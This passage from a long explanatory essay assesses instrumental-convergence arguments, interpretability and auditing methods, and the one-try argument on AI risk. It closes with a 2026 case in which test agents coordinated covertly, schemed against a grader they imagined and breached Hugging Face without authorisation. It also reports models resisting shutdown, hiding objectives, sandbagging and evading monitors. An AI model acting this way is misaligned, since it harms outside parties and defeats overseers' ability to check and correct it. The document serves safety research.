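Thorstad also criticises how the theorem counts outcomes. He imagines replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state might consist of counting sheep in a slightly different way. Suppose that Dreamland has nine states, and that these replace the single outcome O in the example above. Only three of the twelve outcomes now lie on the side of continuing, so continuing is optimal in a quarter of draws rather than three-quarters, and by the theorem's reasoning most agents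 would choose Dreamland.

If that were right, Dreamland would be an easy way to make dangerous AI safe. If it is wrong, that is probably because a sensible agent would see that the nine ways of counting sheep are much alike and would value them about equally. But then we learn little from counting the outcomes on each side until we know which differences the agent cares about, and that applies to the original example too. The informal argument partly survives, because an agent whose goal concerns the outside world would lose nearly all its influence by switching off or entering Dreamland. But the argument now depends on the claim that AI systems will have such goals, which nobody can establish by counting outcomes.

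A further objection is that a relabelled goal may be unlikely. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and values the two outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers gives a man who would rather rob her. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, most of the possible relabellings give a criminal. This does not make Thorstad more likely to have become one, because his values came from his upbringing and not from a random shuffle of the numbers.

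The same is true of AI if training favours some goals over others. Suppose an agent's designers have good reason to be 90% sure that it ranks O, the off state, above A, B and C. Swapping O with each of the others produces three more sets of beliefs, all of which favour continuing. The theorem's count of three to one is correct, but it gives the designers no reason to change their own beliefs, which favour shutting down.

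Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this fault designer neutrality. People want to know what AI systems will do given the choices designers actually make, but the theorems at most describe what would happen if nobody used any judgement. Belrose and Pope found the same weakness in counting arguments about training. It is serious here too, though designers who use judgement can still misjudge what they have produced.

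### Random goals and what follows from them

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires. He found that they would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires they have. According to Thorstad's 2024 paper, the only other tendency Gallow found was to keep options open. None of these biases is a bias towards power over people. Thorstad adds that, on Gallow's view, disempowering humanity might even close options, for instance by leaving an agent with fewer others to deal with.

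Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the bias towards preserving desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that being rational about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. He models our ignorance of an agent's goal by treating the goal as randomly generated, with any assignment of values to outcomes as likely as the same values shuffled. He rules out no goal in advance except complete indifference. He counts an agent as having more power in one position than in another if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes from the first.

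Under these assumptions he proves two main results. A random agent is more likely to choose one position over another if the first offers everything the second does and something more. If the first extends the second's possibilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get there. Survival fits this pattern fairly well, because an agent that stays in operation can usually do nothing and so bring about what would have happened without it.

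However, most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney shows that no definition of power can rank all of them and still predict what a random agent will do. For example, an agent might have one of two kinds of power over four possible outcomes. A *veto* lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A *boost* lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

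| Agent | Expected value with the veto | Expected value with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the others 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the veto, and one that is hard to please prefers the boost. We therefore can't predict which of the two an agent will treat as more power if we know nothing about its goal. Tarsney concludes that the convergence thesis contains some truth but may not help much with prediction.

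He makes an exception for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Whatever the agent wants, being able to bring about any outcome at will is at least as good as any other position, so the problem of ranking disappears. The thesis is therefore most informative about the case Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which one system is far stronger than everyone else, and much less informative about a world of many rivals, where bids for power are risky and usually fail.

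One agent can also gain power without others losing it. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are each so deferential that any of them could have whatever toppings they asked for. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not give way. So whether an AI's power would reduce ours depends again on its goal.

### What defenders reply

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) defend the thesis for future AI agents that surpass humans at virtually all intellectual work. They reply only briefly to Gallow, pointing out that most of his paper concerns single decisions, whereas dangerous behaviour would unfold over many steps, and that what he says about sequences of decisions does not contradict the thesis.

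In the worked example, if the agent had to pick one of the four outcomes at once, each would have the same 25% chance and nothing would favour keeping options open. Continuing is attractive because it comes before the choice of A, B or C, and a task with more steps gives an agent more chances to improve its position first. Tarsney's results support the reply, since he also studies sequences of choices. But his proof that power cannot always rank an agent's options concerns the same kind of sequence, so having many steps strengthens the case but does not settle it.

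Sharadin raises a different objection in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung summarise it, gathering extreme amounts of power does not generally promote a goal better than gathering moderate amounts, and trying to disempower humanity has drawbacks as well as benefits. They reply that the drawbacks would be small for a sufficiently superior system. They also expect developers to have strong incentives to build AI with goals that have no limit in time or space, such as "maximise pleasure" rather than "have fun tonight".

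A simple calculation shows what this exchange turns on. Suppose that a system cares about nothing except its goal. Let b be the share of the goal that it expects to achieve if it behaves itself, v the share that it would achieve with full control, and q the chance that a bid for control succeeds. If a failed bid leaves it with nothing, the bid is worthwhile only when

q × v > b.

A system that wants to deliver one cup of coffee, and expects to manage it 99% of the time, should not try to take full control unless it is more than 99% sure of succeeding. A system that wants as much of something as possible, and that people allow only a thousandth of what it could get with full control, should try if its chance of success is above 0.1%. The defenders' reply therefore depends almost entirely on open-ended goals and great superiority. A system that also cared about people would weigh the harm to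 them against the attempt, and that harm could outweigh any gain.

Some critics doubt that advanced AI will pursue goals so single-mindedly. Its behaviour might come from many competing habits, each active in certain contexts, as the chess engine Leela's cautious moves did. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a system as capable as they describe would surely be able to plan, and that a planner could recognise how power is useful. Even habits could produce dangerous behaviour if training had selected them for their usefulness. This is plausible, but it shows only that such a system would be sensitive to the advantages of power, not that it would pursue power regardless of the consequences. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim only that the argument is credible, and say that establishing it would ultimately take extensive empirical evidence.

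### Reluctance to stop

The evidence people cite most often concerns shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports that researchers have found some leading models carry on with a harmless task after learning that they are about to be shut down. But the argument for existential risk requires the more specific claim that a system would resist if people urgently asked it to stop because its actions were about to cause a catastrophe.

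An agent can prefer to continue, other things being equal, and still prefer to stop when asked. Thorstad's example is his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about people also has more reason to stop after an urgent demand to do so, because it should take the demand as a sign that continuing might be disastrous.

The step from a harmless task to a catastrophe is large, and a single set of tests on today's models cannot support it. But Thorstad's account of why an agent would stop assumes that the agent cares what people want. A learned optimiser indifferent to people would infer from a request to stop only that someone was about to interfere. Thorstad replies that anyone who expects such indifference has to argue for it.

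He is also right that some formal arguments tacitly assume it. He examines a theorem in which Krakovna and Kramar treat every reward that fits an agent's training as equally likely to be the one it learned. On that assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would be no less likely to steal an albino snake, if none had appeared in its training. Today's models generalise much better than that, though they sometimes generalise badly, as GPT-4o did after being trained on insecure code. The assumption is a poor guide to either kind of generalisation.

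### What opacity adds

In the example with four outcomes, the figure of three in four reflects an observer's ignorance of the agent's values, which are definite. Anyone who could read those values would know whether the agent was going to switch off and would not need the theorem. The convergence argument therefore partly substitutes for knowledge that the makers of an opaque system lack.

It is an imperfect substitute, because the makers are not wholly ignorant. They chose the training data and have watched the system behave, which should count for more than symmetry. But they cannot confirm that the system has the goal they tried to instil. If the agent is opaque, the designers who were 90% sure that it ranked the off state highest can judge this only from its behaviour.

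Even without a full description of the goal, it would help to know whether the goal was open-ended and how heavily harm to people counted against a plan. The makers of a system like Carlsmith's power-grid controller would want to know whether it ever considered plans for gaining power. This knowledge wouldn't by itself make the system safe, just as transparency didn't make Glass safe once it was running.

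Convergence can also help the makers of an opaque system, because if very different goals lead to the same few means, people can watch for those means without knowing the goal. An agent that copies itself, acquires computing power it does not need or interferes with its monitors is a cause for concern whatever its goal. But a capable agent could also recognise these warning signs and avoid showing them until people could no longer stop it.

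## How far researchers can see inside, and what it lets them detect

Some optimists deny that neural networks are black boxes. In their essay *AI is easy to control*, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose call them white boxes, because developers can read and change every weight, and they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Byrnes (2023) replies in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that someone who can read all of a network's weights may still be unable to explain what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares agree. The two sides mean different things by "opaque", so both can be right about the facts. The danger depends on how much researchers have managed to explain, and whether it would help them find a fault before it did harm.

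### What a white box is

Pope and Belrose contrast AI systems with brains. Parents can only offer examples, rewards and punishments, and children often do the opposite of what they are told. But a developer can calculate which changes to an AI system's weights would produce a desired change in behaviour. Developers can also repeat an experiment as often as they like and wipe the system's memory each time, which no psychologist can do with a person. A developer can use these advantages without knowing what any particular weight is for.

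The argument from opacity is about explanation and prediction. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of a car's differential, which lets two wheels on the same axle turn at different speeds. A lecture on quantum fields may be true, but it's at the wrong level to help someone understand how a differential works. A list of a network's weights is likewise at the wrong level to explain how the network works.

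Byrnes suggests that everyone stop using both terms and agree on two facts. The first is that if a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades of work to explain why it doesn't answer "banana", whereas the designers of an aeroplane that pitched left in thin air could probably explain why fairly quickly. The second is that anyone who trains a language model can read all its internal numbers and apply gradient descent to them, which nobody can do to a mouse's brain. He thinks neither fact is enough to justify optimism or pessimism.

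Researchers disagree about how much control developers can have over a model without understanding how it works. Pope and Belrose argue that training would tend to break up a secret plan to kill people, because the parts of the network maintaining it could be doing something useful instead. This is plausible for a plan that takes up much of the network. But if a harmful disposition stays idle throughout training, removing it would barely change the score, so gradient descent would probably leave it alone.

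Byrnes points out that a person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and that years of further thought may not erase the desire. He has in mind future systems that learn more like brains do. He is undecided about systems trained like today's language models, and finds both the optimistic and the pessimistic accounts plausible.

Access to the weights gives developers good control over behaviour they can observe and score. They have to find hidden behaviour before they can train it away, and finding it is one of the aims of interpretability.

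### How the methods work

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that people understand a network's decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Researchers have used such knowledge to achieve some practical goals, but predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs is much harder, and nobody can do it for a large model.

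Most methods examine a network's *activations*, the numbers its layers produce as it processes an input. Unlike the network's weights, activations change from one input to the next.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that looks for one chosen concept in the activations. To build a probe for false statements, researchers would run many true and false statements through the network, record the activations h for each, and fit numbers w and b so that

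p = σ(w · h + b)

is close to 1 for the false statements and close to 0 for the true ones. The function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The classifiers that read the Sokoban agent's planned routes were probes. A probe can find only what somebody thought to look for, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that it detects correlations rather than causes. A probe for falsehood might really be responding to statements that sound unusual.

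Researchers can also search for concepts without choosing them beforehand. They can't simply label the neurons, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. To separate the concepts, researchers train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary, and then tries to rebuild the original list. A common version minimises

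‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|,

where ĥ is the rebuilt list, fᵢ is how strongly the autoencoder uses item i, and λ sets how heavily the training penalises using many items at once. The items are called *features*. Researchers label each one by reading the texts that activate it.

According to Amodei, Anthropic found over 30 million features in its medium-sized model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for hedging or hesitating. He believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case those features were at most about 3% of the total.

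A dictionary also loses information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers ran GPT-4 using activations rebuilt with a dictionary of 16 million items, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A dictionary's contents also depend on the text used to build it. Dictionaries built from general text usually lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those built from chat conversations have one. So a model may represent deception even if researchers search its dictionary and find no feature for it.

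### From Dallas to Austin

A list of features does not show how a model uses them. *Circuit tracing* tries to follow the steps from a prompt to an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. The method has five steps:

1. Train a "replacement model", which *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper, describes as a copy with more interpretable parts in place of some of the originals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku it had 30 million features.
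2. Run one prompt through it, and add correction terms wherever its activations differ from those of the real model. Nobody can interpret these terms.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.
4. Discard the features that hardly matter, and group the rest by meaning.
5. Change the corresponding activations in the real model, and check that its answer changes as expected.

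One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The trace showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features for capitals, activated features for saying "Austin". The model also used a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside this two-step reasoning.

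The researchers tested this by *steering*, which means strengthening or weakening features while the model runs. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Interventions were needed to show that the model used the information about Texas, because a probe could only have shown that the activations contained it.

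Steering can also repair a mistake. Many language models used to answer that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9, and gave arguments for the answer when asked to explain it. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, examined the strongest activations in a small model as it answered. Some were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates in general and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky writes in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies that he started applauding when he saw the demonstration, and adds that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

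### How much the explanations cover

The Dallas example is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases their findings covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They found evidence of planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the model wrote the others without planning or their features missed the plans. They also held fixed the parts of the model that move information between words, so the traces do not explain why the model attends to one word rather than another.

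Those prompts were also simple and harmless. The researchers could check their account of the Dallas prompt by trying it on a prompt about Oakland, but that account doesn't help anyone predict what the model would do if it had a chance to copy itself. Partial knowledge of a mechanism can even mislead, as it would have misled anyone who predicted the moves of the chess network Leela from its look-ahead alone.

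Claims about the field's progress vary widely. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the American president that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. One of its partners later admitted, when pressed, that this was untrue. Yudkowsky and Soares guess in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. The width of that range suggests that overall progress is very hard to measure, though it is easier to measure whether a method helps people find a particular fault.

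### The search for a hidden objective

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues published an experiment in which they trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which involved reward hacking, and then trained it further to conceal that objective. Separate teams who did not know the objective then tried to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Amodei writes that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively.

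This is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring directly how much opacity hinders the search for a model's objective. If the model had been as transparent as Deep Blue, all four teams could presumably have read the objective off. Instead, they had to investigate, and one failed. But four teams are far too few to give a reliable rate. Even if we treat the teams as interchangeable, one failure in four is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from under 1% to about 80%.

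In a later experiment by Taylor and colleagues, investigators tried to identify models that deliberately did badly on ability tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that talking to the models was not enough to identify them. Human investigators can investigate a given model only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers have begun to use AI systems instead, because they can start afresh each time.

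### Auditing 56 models

AuditBench is a set of 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model, for example, quietly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another invents citations on AI safety. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations that showed it and others on documents that described it. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using two methods, one more effective than the other.

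The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that could chat with the target and use one extra tool. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat, plus steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |
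| Chat, plus records of another AI's tests | 30.9% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many openings that the target had to continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many messages that the target wrote in the role of a user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many passages that the target continued outside the chat format | 58.0% |

The three best tools used another model to generate a wide variety of prompts, and none of them looked inside the target. Without the other model, the same techniques did no better than chat alone, because the investigator often used them badly or not at all.

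Tools that examined or changed activations helped with the easiest targets, which were trained on documents and with the weaker concealment method, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made results slightly worse on models trained with the stronger concealment method. The hardest targets were trained on conversations and with the stronger method. The investigator succeeded with these only 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool beat chat alone by more than about two percentage points.

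Some individual cases were more encouraging. In one set of runs, the investigator recognised a bias against AI regulation once in 16 attempts with chat alone, and eight times when it could also see sparse features. It got the idea of what to ask about from features concerning AI governance and criticism of governments. But a tool that only varied the prompts led to 15 successes.

Evidence from inside a model is also useful only if the investigator can interpret it. One model had a hidden habit of writing programs that worked only for the expected test cases. Its internal features pointed to competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the habit. Steering models towards honesty was misleading, because it often made them admit to faults they did not have.

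These results may understate what interpretability can do, since the investigator was a small model and a team of experts would probably make better use of the tools. But the task was also unrealistically easy in some ways. The investigator knew that every target had a planted behaviour, so the experiment did not test how often it would wrongly report one in a normal model. It also had ten guesses, so it could be wrong nine times and still succeed. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planting one narrow behaviour may leave clearer traces than a fault that spreads through a model during ordinary training.

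AuditBench also favours tools that use only behavioural evidence, because its models show their faults in situations that a prompt can create. The pessimists worry about a system that would misbehave only after gaining real power, which no prompt can provide. To detect such a system, investigators would need evidence from inside it, but AuditBench gives little reason to think that today's tools would supply that evidence reliably.

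### Words that a model does not write

In late 2025 Google DeepMind turned its interpretability work towards more practical aims. Anthropic published a method in July 2026 that is also fairly practical, since it reads only part of what is happening inside the network instead of providing a full account. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls this method the Jacobian lens. At any point in a model's processing, it shows which words the model is disposed to say, now or later.

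The researchers calculated how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the final layer, for the current word and all later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for each layer, because an effect that persists across many contexts reflects a general readiness to say something. For activations h in that layer, the lens then gives each word in the vocabulary a score,

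softmax(W · norm(J h)),

where W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into words, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns them into proportions that add up to 1. The highest-scoring words are the reading.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, readings of its internal activity included "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In tests of harmful behaviour, words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" could appear in the readings while the model's output contained nothing so explicit. Readings from a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code included "secretly" and "trick".

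The lens may also help with systems that recognise tests. It sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while a model was behaving well in a test. When the researchers removed the corresponding activations, the model could reveal bad behaviour that it had otherwise concealed. A tester who can do this has a better chance of catching a system that behaves well only because it suspects a test, provided the lens detects the suspicion.

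The lens can detect only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and most of the model's features lie outside the part it reads. But that part may be particularly useful. When researchers suppressed the representations it reads, models could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. If dangerous plans need that kind of reasoning, they are more likely than simple bad habits to show up in the readings. That is encouraging for people worried about scheming, though a more capable model might not represent its plans in words at all.

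### Written reasoning as a window

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. This is the easiest way to see inside a model because developers don't have to decode anything. How much the written reasoning reveals depends partly on whether the model needs to write it down. A network can take only a limited number of steps before it produces the next word, so it usually has to write down intermediate steps to make a long plan. But it can solve a short problem, such as naming the capital of the state containing Dallas, without writing anything down first.

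A model's written reasoning can also misrepresent how it reached its answer. One model explained at length why 9.11 was bigger than 9.9, but it had reached that answer partly through associations with dates and Bible verses. Training can make this reasoning less informative too, and may have done so when o3 began to write less about its graders. In September 2026 OpenAI reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

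Reading the activations offers a check on the text, but as with any proxy, the readings would become less trustworthy if developers rewarded a model for clean ones. The model might learn to have better thoughts, or to have bad ones in a form that the lens misses. The July 2026 work gives a more hopeful example of changing what a model thinks. Researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" appeared in its readings.

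### Amodei's target for 2027

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The evidence published by October 2026 fell well short of that. AuditBench's best tool found most of the planted faults on average, but it worked by prompting and was much less reliable on some kinds of model. The Jacobian lens is a real advance and has revealed striking examples, but the published results don't show what share of a model's faults it would catch. Anthropic may have better unpublished tools.

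Amodei was more confident in a separate forecast that a reliable "MRI for AI" would arrive within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, such systems might arrive at least three years before anyone could examine them properly.

### How much understanding would be enough

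To weaken the black-box argument, researchers would have to know what goals guide a model's plans, how much weight it gives to harming people, and when something else in the network could override those goals. They would not have to explain every word the model writes, just as engineers can certify aircraft without tracking each molecule of air. But they would also have to show that their knowledge let them predict the model's behaviour in situations nobody had yet tried. To test this fairly, one team could write down predictions using only the model's internals, and another could create the situations afterwards.

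Partial insight is enough when researchers need only one finding to decide what to do. To correct the error about 9.11, researchers had to find only one influence that they could remove. A single clear reading of a planned deception could justify stopping a system, even if researchers did not understand the rest of the network. It could also provide the direct evidence of danger that Amodei says opacity has prevented people from getting.

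Ruling out a fault is much harder, because it could be in a part nobody has explained. Suppose again that 30% of new systems have disastrous goals, and that inspections never raise a false alarm. Bayes' rule then applies to a clean inspection as it did to a passed test.

If inspections caught 58% of disastrous goals, the success rate of AuditBench's best tool, a clean result would cut the risk from 30% to about 15%. If they caught 90%, which would surely count as detecting most problems, the risk would still be about 4%. To get it below 1 in 1,000, inspections would have to catch about 99.8%. The first two reductions in risk would be well worth having, but neither would justify running a system that could kill everyone.

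Nobody yet knows how often inspections would miss faults that arise by accident. Researchers measured the 58% on faults they had planted, so they knew when the investigator was right. If a model acquires a bad goal in ordinary training and an inspection misses it, the inspection's result looks the same as it would for a model without one.

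## Whether faults can be found and corrected in time

A fault that inspection misses may still show up in the system's behaviour, and its makers can then fix it. Engineers made cars and aircraft safer largely in this way. Anyone who holds the broad claim therefore needs a reason to think this method will fail for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it will fail because the decisive fault will appear only in a system too powerful for anyone to correct. No such system exists, but several incidents in 2026 showed how quickly developers notice and fix faults in weaker ones.

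### The one-try argument

In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares say the central difficulty is "the gap between before and after". Before the gap, an AI cannot kill everyone or resist people who want to change its goals. After it, the AI could kill everyone, so it must never try. Engineers can test their methods only before the gap, but the methods must work after it on the first try.

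This is distribution shift in its hardest form, because nobody can safely stage a situation in which the system really could win.

Yudkowsky and Soares add examples of safeguards that covered less than their designers thought. In late 2022, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 asking in Portuguese still helped users get round the refusal. In the story of Sable, the company can monitor the AI's thoughts until the AI starts to think in concepts that the monitors do not recognise. A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED* similarly says that an overseer with no sense of humour can keep an earnest model in line, but may misread its thoughts once it has learned sarcasm.

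### Whether gradual progress gives more tries

Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between the time before AI could defeat humanity and the time after. They imagine people using genetic engineering to make each generation cleverer than the last. This would eventually produce humans who could easily defeat everyone else, but people would have many generations to spot problems and adjust. They expect the same of AI, and point out that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and patched it.

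Yudkowsky and Soares answer the point about slow growth with an analogy. If people tried to enslave dragons, how fast the dragons grew would hardly matter, because the adults would still kill their keepers. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer.

Collier argues that the "one shot" argument assumes today's systems differ so much from a superintelligence that studying them teaches us nothing, and that the book never defends this assumption. She recalls that Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein almost instantly, but it has spent years in between. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not need a sudden leap. In her comments on the MIRI researcher's reply, she adds that no fixed level of intelligence is enough to take over the world, because success also depends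 on how people and other AIs respond. There may be a wide range of intelligence at which AIs surpass human experts but still could not take over alone.

The MIRI researcher answers that developers may learn something from a weak system that tries to take over and fails, but they don't gain experience of a system that could succeed. Other readers add that a small upgrade can break a safeguard if it changes how the model reasons and the monitors can no longer follow that reasoning.

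A simple model shows where the two sides part. Suppose that 20 dangerous faults emerge, on average, as AI develops from harmless to unbeatable, and that developers cover the distance in k equal steps. They find and mend every fault they can see before taking the next step. Suppose also that h further faults, on average, stay hidden until the system could win. If faults arise independently, the chance that the first unbeatable system has at least one unmended fault is

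1 − e^(−(20/k + h)).

| Steps | Every fault shows at once (h = 0) | One fault, on average, stays hidden (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 95% |
| 100 | 18% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 64% |

Barnett et al. and Collier are right that small steps help enormously if faults show up early. They help much less against faults that stay hidden. When h is 1, no number of steps brings the chance below 63%. The model also assumes that developers fix each visible fault before they move on, which can be compared with what developers did in 2026.

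### How capable the systems of 2026 were

METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes, though it later corrected recent figures downward by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons beyond 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says the horizon doubles roughly every four months.

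AI models' skill at breaking into computers also rose quickly. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cyber capability in February 2026. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the higher "Critical" level.

Every incident of 2026 belongs on the "before" side of the gap, because none of these systems was close to winning a conflict with humanity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

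### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure hacking skill. Each task gives an agent (an AI that carries out long tasks by itself) a known weakness in a piece of software. The agent must use it to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof that it succeeded. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant the agents to have no access to the internet or to one another.

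OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examine the records for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found. On 8 July, an agent concluded, probably correctly, that its task was impossible, and left a note asking for help where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

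The agents divided up the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited agents with little remaining computing budget to take part in experiments that would probably make the recruits fail their own tasks. When one agent realised it had accidentally impersonated another, the group began to sign messages cryptographically. They also had a veto system, although one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before it went ahead.

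On 10 July an agent found working passwords for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The next day hundreds of agents dropped other projects to attack it, and about 700 took part in all. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), they ran their own code inside the company's production systems, read some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including all the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

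The damage was limited, perhaps partly by luck. An unexplained shutdown had removed the leading agents before anyone at OpenAI knew of the attack.

### What the agents were after

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. Submitting those flags would have earned them perfect marks. But they had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, which led them to expect a grader that would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. They spent days looking for ways to deceive such a grader, although OpenAI did not use one.

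Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly part of this effort. They had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in how the tasks were scored, 89 as interested in finding solutions or other agents' attempts, and 66 as wanting passwords or shared equipment more generally. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60%. The researchers did not have time to check these labels closely and note that the motives overlap.

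OpenAI's report describes the same behaviour as an attempt to find the answers online. The difference matters a little, because stealing answers lets an agent cheat on one test, while studying the grader could teach it to cheat on all of them. Under either description, the behaviour was an example of Goodhart's law, since the agents pursued a passing mark in ways that made the mark useless as a measure.

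Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. Scruples occasionally stopped an agent, as when one refused to take part and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it counted as manipulating a real person. But a search of about 1,300 records found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried.

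These agents seem to have been trying to get good marks, for themselves and often for one another. They were not plotting against humanity, and when they tried to hide things, it was almost always from the grader they imagined. The episode still fits the theory of instrumental convergence in one respect, because many agents gathered access without a clear idea of what they would use it for. It also shows that a dull goal can lead to a crime if enough capable agents pursue it persistently.

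### Ten weeks of warnings

Nobody at OpenAI had foreseen the attack, but CyberScoop reported that the behaviour behind it had emerged more than two months earlier. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a file it could not reach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of the signs that followed and failed to act on others. The table lists the main signs, mostly from OpenAI's report.

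| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this activity |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's internal network during ExploitGym | Staff traced the activity to the test and advised that it need not stop |
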